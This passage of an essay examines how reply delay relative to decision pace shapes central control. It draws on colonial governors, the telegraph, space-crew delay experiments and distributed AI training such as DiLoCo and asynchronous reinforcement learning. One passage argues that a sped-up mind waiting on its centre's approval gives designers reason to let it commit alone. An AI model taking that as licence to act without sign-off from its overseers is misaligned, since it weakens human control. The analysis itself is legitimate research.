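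The stale-order formula helps explain that threshold. Information T periods old removes ρ^(2T)V from the expected squared error, so a fresh report, which is one period old, removes ρ²V. A subordinate who reads one report per period can at best pass on reports that are two, three, four and more periods old, which together remove (ρ⁴ + ρ⁶ + ρ⁸ + …)V. That sum equals ρ⁴V/(1 − ρ²), which is at most ρ²V when ρ² is at most one half. So if information loses at least half its value in the time it takes to read one report, a single fresh report is worth at least as much as any summary the subordinate could send.

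In a later version of the paper, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) state a more general "iron law of delay", that only a limited amount of recent information can enter any one decision, however many managers an organisation has. If each step combines two items and takes a day, a decision can use at most eight items from the past three days. To illustrate how centralisation adds delay, they consider firms that each choose the better of two projects. Separate firms can all choose within one period, but if n firms merge and want the best n of all 2n projects, comparing them in pairs takes more than log₂ n periods.

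Old information can therefore limit an organisation's size, but it doesn't always. Under some assumptions, a large organisation can copy a small one's forecasting method and do at least as well per unit, because one process carries information about the others. If the processes are independent, recent information gets crowded out as the organisation grows, and further growth eventually becomes unprofitable.

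Van Zandt (2002), in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, a preliminary paper, comes closest to comparing the two paces directly. He considers a hierarchy of offices that divide resources among shops. An office with s subordinates and information of age L contributes

σ²(s − 1)b^L

where σ² measures how volatile the environment is and b, between 0 and 1, is lower when the environment changes faster. The head office has the oldest information, because reports reach it through every level below. Its contribution never falls to zero, so if managers cost nothing, it always pays to put a head office over several equal and independent hierarchies. If managers have to be paid, there is a size beyond which the head office's information is worth less than its wages.

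That size is at most (w/σ²)^(1/ln b) shops, where w is the wage. If w is 1 per cent of σ² and b is 0.5, the limit is about 770 shops. If the environment changes twice as fast, b falls to 0.25 and the limit falls to its square root, about 28. Faster managers, by contrast, lead to larger and more centralised organisations.

Van Zandt adds that when every firm processes information faster, each firm's competitors also change faster, and the two effects oppose each other. Van Zandt and Radner suggest this as one reason Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 1994 that information technology was linked to smaller firms, although they leave the question open. A fast AI centre among fast AI rivals could be in a similar position.

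Everyone in these models works for the same goal, and an office gets more discretion because its information is fresher than its superior's. Faster processing helps more here than it did with Douglas's mail. The delay in the models comes from reading and adding up information, which faster managers finish sooner, while Douglas's delay came from the time letters took to travel.

### Instructions for those who cannot ask in time

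A centre that cannot tell a subsystem what to do in each case can still tell it how to choose. Control theorists have worked out what such instructions look like when several controllers share one goal but hear from one another late. Hans Witsenhausen proposed one such arrangement, "n-step delayed sharing", in 1971. As Nayyar, Teneketzis and Mahajan define it, each controller knows everything the others saw and did until n steps ago, plus its own more recent observations. When n is zero, all the controllers have the same information, and as n grows they come closer to working without any exchange.

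Even with a common goal, the problem is hard. Witsenhausen asserted a general form for the best strategies, but Varaiya and Walrand found a counterexample with a delay of only two steps (discussed in *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, 2021). *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2011) later established the form of the best strategies for such delays. Extending one older method from a single step of delay to any number is still an open challenge, according to *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025).

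The solution uses an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all the controllers already share. The right action also depends on what each controller has seen since, so the coordinator chooses a rule that assigns an action to every recent history a controller might have. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) extends this approach to a wider class of problems and shows how to find the rules by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. Lytton's instruction to admit foreigners to the gold fields so long as they obeyed the law was a simple rule of this kind, and it applied to miners he had never heard of.

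Decision pace does matter here, because the delay n is counted in steps. If a controller makes one of two possible observations at each step, a complete rule has to cover 1,024 recent histories for a delay of 10 steps and about a million for a delay of 20. A faster subsystem takes more steps during the same delay, so in principle its rule has to cover far more histories. In a slowly changing world, though, most of those histories rarely occur, and a thousand identical thermometer readings need only one entry in the rule.

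### Decisions that need no answer

Some work needs no coordination, however long a reply takes. In computer science, the CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", defines which work this is. A program is monotone if new input can add to its earlier output but never contradict it. According to *Keeping CALM* (2019), a program can give consistent results on many machines without coordination if and only if it is monotone.

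In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein (2026) extends the theorem to a much wider range of systems and illustrates it with an election. Three voters each cast one ballot for candidate a or b, and the ballots arrive at different times. After two votes for a, any machine can announce that a has won, because the third ballot cannot change the result. After one vote for each, it can announce that nobody has a majority yet, because a later win would add to that statement without contradicting it. But before it announces "no majority" as the final result, it must make sure that the third ballot will never count, for example by closing the polls.

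Hellerstein calls this kind of irrevocable decision a commitment. It rules out a possibility that no remaining option can make up for. Coordination, whether by locks or by agreement among machines, enforces the commitments a task requires. Tasks that require none can stay both available and consistent even when the machines cannot communicate at all.

This gives a sharper way to decide which decisions to count. A subsystem that gathers observations or tests designs could take a billion steps before receiving a message from its centre without conflicting with the rest of the system, but one that spends from a shared budget may need an answer before its first payment. Sir Bartle Frere's war in southern Africa was roughly the second kind of decision, a commitment, while Douglas's provisional proclamation on gold in 1857 was not. The theorem covers only consistency, so every copy of a program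 can still reach the same result when that result is one the centre would never have wanted.

When a subsystem needs the centre's agreement before making a commitment, the burden of waiting depends on the subsystem's pace. A reply from across the Earth seems almost immediate to a person, but feels more than a day away to a mind sped up a million-fold. If that mind has no other useful work while it waits, its designers have a reason to let it commit alone, even when the world would barely change in the meantime and the centre's answer would still be good.

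## Evidence from telegraphs, crises and space crews

Reply time and decision pace have usually changed together. Steamships sped up the mail, but they also brought more trade, more settlers and more decisions for governors. A few kinds of human cases come close to separating the two. The telegraph cut reply times from months to hours for officials who stayed in the same posts. In crises, events sped up but the mail did not. More recently, researchers have delayed messages between space crews and the ground by set amounts, and have sometimes also varied the urgency of the work.

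### What the telegraph did to officials abroad

The largest dataset comes from *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of territory that great powers gained by coercion between 1816 and 2014. It classes a gain as inadvertent if people on the spot planned and carried it out without authorisation from leaders in the capital. Of the 251 gains, 55 were inadvertent, including Tahiti, which France annexed in 1842, and the Zulu Kingdom, which Britain took in 1879 after Sir Bartle Frere's war.

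Where the territory had a telegraph station at the time, 8 per cent of gains were inadvertent (10 of 131), compared with 38 per cent (45 of 120) where it had none. A station was still associated with a 23-percentage-point lower probability that a gain was inadvertent in a model that also allowed for the year, the distance from the capital, wider wars and several features of the conquering state. Telegraph lines reached remote places late, so distance or other changes over the nineteenth century might otherwise have explained the difference. Distance itself had almost no effect in the model. The time a message took, rather than the distance it travelled, seems to have weakened a capital's control.

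The study covers only successful gains, so it is hard to tell what the telegraph changed. An officer might have stopped trying to seize land because he knew an order to withdraw could arrive the next day. He might have tried as often as before but had to give the land back, in which case his attempt does not appear in the data. Or he might have cabled for permission and received it, and the conquest would then count as intentional. In each case he had less discretion than before, but he may have wanted the land just as much.

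There are many exceptions. Leaders authorised 75 gains in places that had no telegraph station, so slow mail did not make central control impossible. The latest inadvertent gain on the list is Japan's conquest of Manchuria in 1932. Tokyo had long been able to send telegrams to its army there, but fast communication did little to restrain officers who were willing to act without their government.

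Leaders also chose which conquests to keep. Only 9 per cent of gains that risked trouble with another strong state were inadvertent, compared with 32 per cent of other gains. *Inadvertent Expansion* attributes this to leaders' reluctance to accept land their officials had taken at such risk. Officials' apparent freedom therefore depended partly on whether their superiors liked the result.

In *The Agency Problem of Empire*, Hill concluded that London supervised governors mainly by giving each colony's inhabitants a stake in how well the governor ruled. This suggests a kind of supervision that did not depend on the mail. Hill used governors' salaries from 1864 to 1911 and the spread of the telegraph network to examine whether London had paid governors generously when slow mail made them hard to supervise, so that they would have more to lose if dismissed, and then paid them less once cables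 made supervision easier. Salaries are at best an indirect sign of how freely governors acted.

Ambassadors provide a closer test, because the telegraph sped up their messages but left their role otherwise much the same. According to Spokojny (2023), in *Review Essay 516*, Lord Palmerston exclaimed, "By God, this is the end of diplomacy!" when he received his first diplomatic telegram in the 1860s. Reviewing the standard history of the change, *Under the Wire* (Nickles, 2003), Steury (2004) explains that messages that had taken weeks or months now took less than a day. Foreign ministries responded by sending more instructions and demanding more reports, and ambassadors lost much of their freedom of action.

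The pace of diplomacy also rose, which offset some of the effect of faster replies. If the wait for a reply fell from 60 days to one, an ambassador would have needed to face sixty times as many questions per day to keep decisions per reply at the old level. Embassy staff did have far more to do, partly because they had to encode and decipher every telegram, but nothing suggests an increase on that scale.

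Steury suspects that envoys exaggerated their loss of autonomy. Senior diplomats in important posts still had influence, and most governments hesitated to ignore their advice. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Under the Wire*, Nickles likewise concludes that the telegraph did not always deprive diplomats of autonomy.

Cost also limited the telegraph's effect. In November 1866, the US secretary of state, William Seward, sent his first enciphered telegram to France by the Atlantic cable. It cost $19,540.50, three times his annual salary. Prices later fell, but on 13 July 1914 Frank Mallett, the US vice-consul general in Budapest, was still under orders to be frugal, so he sent his warnings of war by letter. They reached Washington on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Even an official with access to a telegraph could wait weeks for an answer to any question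 that did not seem worth the price of a cable.

### When events speed up and messages do not

On 8 November 1861, during the American Civil War, a US Navy captain stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and, without orders from Washington, took two Confederate envoys off it. No transatlantic cable was working, so the news did not reach London until 27 November. Britain's demand for the envoys' release reached Lord Lyons, its minister in Washington, on 18 December, 40 days after the seizure. Although both countries feared a war, Lyons said little and waited for instructions rather than trying to settle the matter himself. The US government agreed to release the men on 26 December.

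The crisis raised the stakes and made the public impatient, but Lyons could wait because the envoys were prisoners in a fort in Boston harbour and would still be there when his instructions came. James Douglas waited nearly three times as long in 1858, while thousands of miners kept arriving. The important difference seems to be whether the problem grew during the wait.

Slow mail may have helped in such disputes. According to Steury, people who lived with the telegraph came to miss the weeks in which tempers could cool, and the publisher's summary of *Under the Wire* links faster disputes to more emotional decisions by statesmen. If that is right, a longer reply time can improve a decision as long as neither side does anything irreversible in the meantime. The captain who stopped the *Trent* acted without asking his government, but it could still undo what he had done.

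The figures in *Inadvertent Expansion* allow a rough test across many cases. Wars speed events up, so if a high pace of events frees local officials, unauthorised gains should be more common in wartime, given the same quality of communication. In the raw figures, however, inadvertent gains were less often part of a wider war or its immediate aftermath (38 per cent) than intentional ones (56 per cent). After allowing for the telegraph and the other factors, war was associated with a probability of inadvertent gain about 3 percentage points higher, but the margin of error was 13 points either way.

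This result neither supports the second premise nor rules it out. War also makes ministers pay closer attention and gives them reasons to issue orders in advance, which could cancel out the effect of a faster pace. A better test would count the questions that reached officials each month, but the data contain only the conquests.

The July 1914 crisis moved slowly for most of its course, although it is a familiar example of events moving too fast even for the telegraph. Faster cables could not shorten the time a government needed to decide. After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June, Vienna took more than three weeks to send Serbia an ultimatum. Steury concludes that speed was not the problem, and puts part of the blame on the hesitation of the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey.

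If a telegram and its answer took a day, governments could have exchanged messages more than 20 times before the ultimatum. Serbia then had 48 hours to respond, enough for about two exchanges. The telegraph was no slower, but each exchange now took half the available time. The last days of the crisis therefore fit the idea that delay matters relative to the pace of events. They are poor evidence about distant officials, though, because the telegraph had brought the decisions for war to ministers and monarchs in the capitals, who still ran out of time.

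### Delays imposed on space crews

Colonies did not get telegraph stations at random, so the historical comparisons always leave room for other explanations. Experimenters, by contrast, can impose a delay on one task and not on the next.

Kintz and Palinkas (2016), in *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station*, describe an experiment in which three astronauts in orbit and 18 support staff on the ground carried out ten tasks together. In four of the tasks, voice, text and video arrived 50 seconds late in each direction, so an answer took at least 100 seconds. These four were routine cleaning; loading rubbish into a cargo craft, which was critical but familiar; repairing research equipment, which was new to the crew but less critical; and spacesuit maintenance, which was both new and critical.

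The crew completed all ten tasks, but on the delayed ones they reported stress, frustration, lower well-being and poorer communication, according to a NASA review, Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025), *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research in Preparation for Missions*. Lawrence Palinkas, who led the experiment, said in Dunn (2015), *NASA is laser-focused on deep space communication*, that tasks took longer when someone had to ask a further question or clear up a misunderstanding. More autonomy improved both mood and performance.

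The experiment included only one delayed task of each type, so it cannot show which type the delay harmed most. It was also a mild test. NASA's operations managers had suggested 50 seconds as a delay that would not endanger the station, and data from the station's equipment arrived without any added delay. Each task had to last at least an hour and involve more than four messages. A task that only just met both conditions would produce about 0.14 messages during each 100-second wait. The actual rate may have been higher, but Kintz and Palinkas report that the astronauts asked for future tests with more communication and more time pressure.

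A later experiment compared routine and urgent work under a much longer delay. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (Diamond, Leon and de León, 2025) reports on ground controllers during a 21-day simulated mission, part of which had a delay of 20 minutes in each direction. The controllers finished every task without the delay, but with it they did not finish 12.5 per cent of routine tasks and 33.3 per cent of "off-nominal" ones, in which something had gone wrong.

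The second premise predicts this result, but the sample was small. The published percentages are consistent with as few as 24 routine tasks, three of them incomplete, and six off-nominal tasks, two of them incomplete. If those were the actual numbers, finishing one more off-nominal task would have almost closed the gap between the two rates of incomplete tasks.

The controllers' ratings of their workload show a different pattern. The delay raised the average rating from 34.0 to 38.6 for routine tasks and from 52.8 to 58.7 for off-nominal ones. The delay therefore added about five or six points in both conditions, while a fault added about 20. Controllers rated off-nominal tasks with instant communication as more work than routine tasks with a 40-minute reply time. If delay and urgency multiplied each other, as they do in the formula for decisions per reply, the delay should have added much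 more to the workload for off-nominal tasks than for routine ones.

Other experiments suggest that the form of the work matters as much as its urgency. In *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing* (Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), instructors guided novices through five stitches with either almost no delay or a four-second delay. The delayed group took longer, but the difference had shrunk by the fifth stitch, and the stitches were equally good. A similar study in the review by Karasinski and colleagues found that experts could guide ultrasound scans well with a one-way delay of 2.5 seconds. In both cases the expert could give an instruction and then let the other person carry it out.

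A delay that is tolerable for one exchange can ruin a task that needs several in a row. In one simulated mission in the same review, people had to relay messages to one another until the messages reached their destination. Four out of five arrived when there was no delay, but only one out of five arrived when the delay was 180 seconds.

Delay can also have benefits. In a 2014 laboratory study by Fischer and Mosier, teams took significantly longer to repair system failures when communication was delayed, but the results suggest that teams without a delay may have been more likely to make the wrong repair.

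Researchers can also work out how a real emergency would have gone with slower messages, as Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) did for faults on the Apollo missions and the space station in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*. During the Apollo 13 accident, ground staff believed the crew had 18 minutes of power left in a fuel cell, but the normal procedure for transferring the navigation data took about 20 minutes. The ground staff shortened the procedure as they went along and read the steps out over the radio. At one point in the transcript, the astronauts needed four exchanges to take down a four-line instruction. A reply time of 14 seconds, the longest NASA expects on the Moon, would have added about 45 seconds to those four exchanges alone.

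From such cases Parisi and colleagues derived a rough scale of the work that has to pass from the ground to the crew:

| Round-trip delay | What changes |
|---|---|
| Near zero | The ground commands the vehicle and can step in at once |
| About 3 seconds | The crew takes over tasks that need direct manual control, such as piloting |
| 5 to 10 seconds | The ground can no longer effectively oversee some of the crew's actions |
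| 1 to 5 minutes | The crew makes some urgent decisions alone |
| About 10 minutes | The crew takes over all tactical work, including the first response to unexpected faults |

On this scale, the crew gains discretion over one kind of work at a time, starting with the fastest. But the scale is not independent evidence for the second premise. Parisi and colleagues had no mission data for delays above three seconds, so they estimated the later steps by comparing the delay with the time each task allows, which assumes that the premise is true.

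Their example of a failed cooling loop on the station shows how one incident can require both fast and slow decisions. When the loop shut down in 2013, about 30 alarms went off. Controllers on the ground immediately began restarting it and worked out which systems to power down before they overheated. The full investigation and repair took 12 days. On the way to Mars, with a reply time of 40 minutes, a crew of four could have received only three answers in the first two hours, but more than 400 over the 12 days. The crew would have had to handle the first hours alone, but the ground could still have led the investigation.

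Delay is easier to tolerate when the work can wait. *Opportunities and Challenges of Promoting Scientific Dialog* notes that robots on Mars succeed with intermittent links and delays of several minutes, while human missions have relied on close contact with the ground. A rock that a rover is about to examine will usually still be there the next day, but an answer that late may be useless to a crew with a failing cooling system.

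A shorter delay can make work at the centre more hectic. During simulated Mars fieldwork, scientists at mission support made more "frantic" decisions with a one-way delay of 5 minutes than with one of 15, according to *Tactical Scientific Decision-Making during Crewed Astrobiology Mars Missions*. With the shorter delay they had ten more minutes to decide, but they also felt more able to influence the crew during the work, so they tried harder to do so. Foreign ministries had reacted in much the same way to the telegraph. Decision pace therefore depends partly on reply time, because people at the centre intervene more when they expect their answer to arrive in time.

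Crews used their freedom when delays were longer. According to Karasinski and colleagues, crew members in HERA, a NASA habitat for simulated missions, ignored messages from the ground that were outdated or unrelated to their current task. Ground staff in another study said the delay made it harder for them to assert themselves with the crew. Interviewees also mentioned less micromanagement, closer bonds within the crew, and some severe loneliness.

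It is less clear whether delay also weakened the bond between the crew and the ground. Some interviewees thought it did. But when Fischer and Mosier studied a simulated mission in 2020, the crew's sense of cohesion with the ground did not depend much on the delay, and may instead have declined as the mission went on. In an earlier 105-day simulation, crew members welcomed greater autonomy, but the delay changed along with it, so the researchers could not separate the two effects. None of these results concerns a crew whose goals came to differ from the ground's.

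The best test of the ratio would vary delay and urgency independently. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* describes such a study, planned by NASA researchers, in which pairs of participants would do both routine and off-nominal tasks with six delays from zero to 12 seconds. If the ratio is the right measure, a short delay during an urgent task should do about as much harm as a proportionally longer one during a slow task.

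### Hanson's reply to Henson

Keith Henson's prediction was about whole cultures, not officials or crews. In *Henson On Ems*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson called most of Henson's figures reasonable given his assumptions, but rejected two of those assumptions. He doubted that competition for sexual partners would push uploaded minds to run as fast as possible, because they might not be able to afford it. He also denied that the size of a culture depends on how far apart people can talk without delay. He pointed out that people had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and that there are many cultures today even though everyone can talk almost instantly. He added that the size of cities has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour.

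The first of these historical points is a strong objection to Henson's limit of two subjective seconds. Even at a million-fold speed-up, a reply from the far side of the Earth would seem to take much less time than the weeks-long delays that older cultures survived. It would feel like three weeks only at a speed-up of about 14 million. Henson's 300-metre communities could therefore be neighbourhoods within a much larger culture. Hanson thought that some unit of organisation might form at that scale, with important interactions still taking place at larger ones.

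His point about the present is weaker. The survival of many cultures shows that instant communication is not enough to merge them, but delay may still have helped to separate them. Their languages and customs formed over centuries of slow travel and could outlast it by generations. Henson claimed only that the world was moving towards a single culture, and the number of cultures at one moment is little evidence of the direction of change.

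Hanson's examples also don't settle whether the *ratio* of delay to pace matters, as Jacob Cannell proposed. Cultures that held together despite weeks of delay may also have changed slowly, so that few new ideas arose in one place before the previous ones had reached the others. A counterexample to Cannell's proposal would be a culture that held together even though it changed quickly and exchanged news slowly.

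Even if Hanson is entirely right about culture, the question of control remains open. Douglas and Lytton shared a language, a legal tradition and a sovereign, but Douglas still had to govern for a whole summer without an answer.

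## Copies of a model that train apart between synchronisations

Engineers who train large AI models regularly run something like the experiment we can't run on James Douglas's summer, which would be to repeat it with faster mail. They start several copies of a model in the same state, let each one train separately for a set number of steps, and then synchronise them. They can choose the number of steps and measure how much the time apart harms the result.

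### One round of DiLoCo

A language model is a long list of numbers called parameters. In each training step, a program feeds the model a batch of text, works out which direction to move each parameter so that the model predicts that text better, and moves it slightly. The direction is the gradient, and the learning rate controls the size of the move. In data-parallel training, the standard method for training on many machines, each machine handles part of the batch and all of them average their gradients at every step, so their copies of the model stay identical. This requires very fast links, which machines at separate sites seldom have.

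DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication" training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues proposed in 2023, lets the copies, or replicas, differ for a while. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, describe a round that goes as follows:

1. Every replica receives the same parameters.
2. Each replica trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data.
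3. Each replica compares its new parameters with the ones it started from. The difference records how far, and in which direction, the round has moved it.
4. The replicas exchange these differences and average them.
5. An "outer" optimiser adds the average to the old shared parameters, along with some momentum from earlier rounds. Every replica then replaces its own parameters with the result.

Suppose one parameter starts a round at 10, and two replicas finish with 10.4 and 10.8. Their changes of 0.4 and 0.8 average 0.6, so without momentum both replicas begin the next round at 10.6.

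H is the number of training steps between messages, so engineers already measure the replicas' time apart in much the same unit as decisions per reply. In basic DiLoCo, however, the replicas stop training while they exchange their changes, so decisions per reply are zero.

### What longer intervals cost

Horoi and colleagues trained models with 178 million parameters and measured their loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the piece of text that comes next. The loss was 2.881 with synchronisation at every step and 2.950 with eight replicas that synchronised every 30 steps. That rise of about 0.07 means the probability was about 7 per cent lower on average. The table starts from the eight-replica, 30-step setup and compares longer intervals with larger numbers of replicas.

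| Increase | Longer interval, 8 replicas | More replicas, 30-step interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.950 (30 steps) | 2.950 (8 replicas) |
| 2 times | 2.957 (60 steps) | 3.005 (16 replicas) |
| 4 times | 2.976 (120 steps) | 3.077 (32 replicas) |
| 8 times | 3.008 (240 steps) | 3.195 (64 replicas) |

Making the interval eight times longer added 0.058 to the loss, while using eight times as many replicas added 0.245. Part of the second increase comes from the experiment's design, because the replicas shared a batch of fixed size and each of the 64 therefore learned from an eighth as much text per step. Even so, the number of replicas seems to have mattered more here than the time they spent apart.

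Plain averaging also caused some of the higher loss. Horoi and colleagues tried a different outer step, IsoLoCo, which evens out the average change so that a few directions do not dominate it. This lowered the loss for 64 replicas from 3.195 to 3.062. With four replicas the loss was 2.864, better than synchronising at every step, but a single replica with the same outer step did better still (2.842), so the gain did not come from training apart.

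The slow rise in loss with H fits a simple calculation of how far replicas drift apart. Each replica's batch is a random sample, so each step has a random part. If η is the learning rate and σ² the variance of the gradient, the random part of one step has variance η²σ². Over H independent steps the variances add up to η²σ²H, and the gap between two replicas has twice that variance:

average squared distance ≤ 2η²σ²H

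*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) derives this kind of limit for a simplified optimiser under strong assumptions about stability. The typical distance grows in proportion to η√H, where η is the learning rate and H is the interval between synchronisations. Quadrupling the interval or doubling the learning rate therefore doubles the distance.

Engineers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, so replicas should be able to stay apart for longer towards the end. An existing method, the Quadratic Synchronization Rule, makes the interval proportional to 1/η², which is exactly what keeps η²H constant. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, adjust the interval from measurements made during the run instead. After each round, their program checks how far the replicas moved and how well their moves agreed. For N replicas, it measures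 agreement by

C = N × (length of the average change)² / (average squared length of the individual changes)

C equals N if all the replicas made the same change, about 1 if their changes were unrelated, and 0 if the changes cancelled out. When the replicas move unusually far or agree unusually little, the program shortens the interval.

He and colleagues tested this on a model with 215 million parameters, using eight replicas and 50,000 steps. DiLoCo synchronised 100 times, once every 500 steps, and finished with a loss of 2.8020. AutoLoCo synchronised 73 times and reached 2.7842. Synchronising at every step gave 2.7233. The quadratic rule synchronised only 41 times but finished at 2.8793, although that version averaged the parameters directly, without DiLoCo's outer momentum.

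In a smaller test with four replicas, AutoLoCo with adaptive intervals alone had a slightly higher final training loss than DiLoCo (2.8310 against 2.8251). It achieved a lower loss than DiLoCo, at 2.8116, only when it also adjusted the outer optimiser to the amount of training in each round, so that an update from 750 steps was handled differently from one from 500.

A small rise in loss can come with a bigger fall in usefulness. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) used DiLoCo to train a 550-million-parameter chatbot on eight replicas that synchronised every 100 steps. After this first stage of training, it scored 0.1788 on a general benchmark, against 0.2065 for a model trained with constant synchronisation. After fine-tuning for conversation, the gap was much larger, with scores of 0.0157 and 0.1190 on a chat benchmark. A third model, trained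 first with DiLoCo and then with constant synchronisation, did no better (0.0140).

Acker and colleagues suggest that the cause is "representation drift", in which the replicas come to encode text differently and the average of their encodings is less coherent than any one of them. They did not measure the encodings directly. The DiLoCo model also entered fine-tuning with a loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher, more than twice the gap that Horoi and colleagues found for a smaller model after extensive tuning, so poorly tuned settings may account for some of the damage.

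He and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem when they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters. On a programming test, the model scored 25.6 per cent with constant synchronisation (6,490 synchronisations), 15.2 per cent with DiLoCo (65) and 22.6 per cent with AutoLoCo (49). Because AutoLoCo scored higher than DiLoCo with fewer synchronisations, most of DiLoCo's shortfall came from how it handled the intervals between them rather than from their length.

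### Copies that do not wait

In basic DiLoCo, one slow or broken replica holds up all the others at the end of a round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes this wait. Each replica trains continuously while a central program collects changes in the background. The program waits only for a minimum number of replicas, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back updated parameters one fragment at a time. Each replica replaces its own version of a fragment when the updated one arrives.

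This design has both an interval and a delay, τ, which is the number of steps a replica takes between sending a fragment and receiving the updated one. The Google team set τ to 2. If one step counts as one decision, τ is the number of decisions per reply.

In simulated tests of the design, each chip failed once a year on average. At that rate, some chip in a system of 2.4 million fails about every 13 seconds. A single tightly connected system that could drop its failed parts used 40 per cent of its capacity for useful work. Splitting it into 16 independent replicas raised this to 86 per cent. The reason for accepting some disagreement between replicas resembles the reason for giving governors discretion, since making every part wait for agreement does more harm than the disagreement does.

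*Decoupled DiLoCo* also reports results comparable to standard training on text and image tasks, with no harm to later fine-tuning. This is evidence against Acker and colleagues' fear that training replicas apart inevitably ruins a model for fine-tuning, although the two experiments differed in scale and in how often the replicas exchanged parameters.

Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues avoid waiting in another way. In one version of their method, each replica starts its next round from its own latest parameters while the averaging of all the replicas proceeds in the background. This doubles their upper bound on the squared distance between replicas, regardless of how many there are. In other versions, the replicas average in random pairs, which removes about half of the squared disagreement each time. If a link fails, the replicas differ slightly more, but training continues.

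### Learning from an older model's answers

Developers usually follow this first stage of training with reinforcement learning. The model attempts mathematics or programming problems, software scores the answers, and a trainer adjusts the parameters to make successful answers more likely. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem and the trainer compares each answer's score with the group's average.

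*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest 1 per cent of the answers a model writes during training can be more than ten times as long as the median, and that most machines sit idle if the trainer waits for every answer to finish. To avoid this, asynchronous training uses one set of machines to write answers with a slightly old copy of the model while another set keeps updating it. The resulting delay, called staleness, is measured as the number of updates between the version that wrote an answer and the version that learns from it.

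This is a fairly direct test of the claim that the mind's own pace matters as well as the world's. The mathematics problems stay the same during training, but the answers go out of date because the model learning from them has changed.

Small lags do little harm. Hu and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan built a system that caps the lag. Over 100 steps, runs with the cap set to 1 and 3 closely tracked a run with no lag, although the run with a cap of 3 learned somewhat more slowly. The system has been Meituan's default for asynchronous training since 2025, and the company used it to train a model with about 500 billion parameters.

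Larger lags can make a model's performance collapse. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, compared two runs that differed only in lag. With a lag of 1, the model's benchmark score stayed near 0.30, while with a lag of 8 it rose to about 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, found that a smaller model collapsed at around step 220 with a lag of 8, step 150 with a lag of 16 and step 130 with a lag of 32, and none of these runs recovered.

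But a lag of 8 doesn't always make training collapse. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) excluded answers more than a set number of updates old. Over the first 400 steps, higher limits slowed early learning, most of all at 8, but the researchers do not report a collapse. Many of the answers they used would have been well under the age limit, which may explain part of the difference.

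Li and colleagues also found that some of the lag built up while the model was writing answers, and the rest while finished answers waited in a queue. If three batches are waiting and the trainer uses one per update, a new answer will be three updates older by the time the trainer uses it. Writing answers faster only lengthens such a queue. Li and colleagues discarded surplus answers, choosing which ones partly by how much the model had changed since writing them. This matched the performance of training without lag while using 47 per cent less processor time.

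The lag that engineers choose doesn't alone determine the mismatch during training. Yang and colleagues point out that the software that writes answers and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. Some mismatch therefore exists even at a lag of zero.

### Lag multiplied by step size

A count of updates is not enough, mainly because updates differ in size. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the number and size of updates separately. They used ordinary GRPO to train Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. The machines that wrote answers received new parameters every S updates, so their lag repeatedly rose from zero to S − 1 updates and dropped back to zero.

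Song and colleagues combined three values of S with four learning rates. The table shows the update at which each run collapsed, meaning its reward dropped abruptly and severely. The number in brackets is S multiplied by the learning rate. Learning rates and products are in millionths.

| Updates between synchronisations (S) | Learning rate 1 | Learning rate 0.5 | Learning rate 0.2 | Learning rate 0.1 |
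|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 (8) | 64 (4) | stable (1.6) | stable (0.8) |
| 16 | 32 (16) | 64 (8) | 160 (3.2) | stable (1.6) |
| 32 | 32 (32) | 64 (16) | 160 (6.4) | 320 (3.2) |

Both models gave the same results. Every run in which S times the learning rate was 1.6 or less remained stable, and every run in which this product was 3.2 or more collapsed. An interval of eight updates ruined the model within 32 updates at the highest learning rate but did no visible harm at a fifth of that rate. Further runs with S at 32 narrowed the gap between 1.6 and 3.2. At a learning rate of 0.08, a product of 2.56, the model was still stable after about 1,400 updates.

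The product predicts whether a run collapses, but not when. The time of collapse depended only on the learning rate. In all nine collapsing runs, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates before the collapse was 32 millionths, whether the interval was 8, 16 or 32.

A lower learning rate can therefore either remove the instability or only postpone it, and a short test may not show which. With S at 32, lowering the rate from 0.2 to 0.1 delayed the collapse from update 160 to update 320, so a test that ended at update 200 would have missed it. If lowering the rate to 0.08 had also only postponed the collapse, it would have come at update 400, but none came in 1,400 updates. The 100-step comparison by Hu and colleagues was likewise too short to rule out a later collapse, so Meituan's long use of the system is the stronger evidence.

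Song and colleagues explain the pattern as a feedback loop:

1. The trainer moves away from the version that wrote the answers. The gap is at most the lag times the learning rate times the largest size of a normalised step.
2. The gap biases the next gradient. The larger the gap, the larger the bias can be.
3. If the bias pushes the model further in the direction in which it has just moved, the next update widens the gap.
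4. When the loop is weak compared with the random noise in the gradients, it dies out. Above a certain value of lag times learning rate, it keeps itself going.
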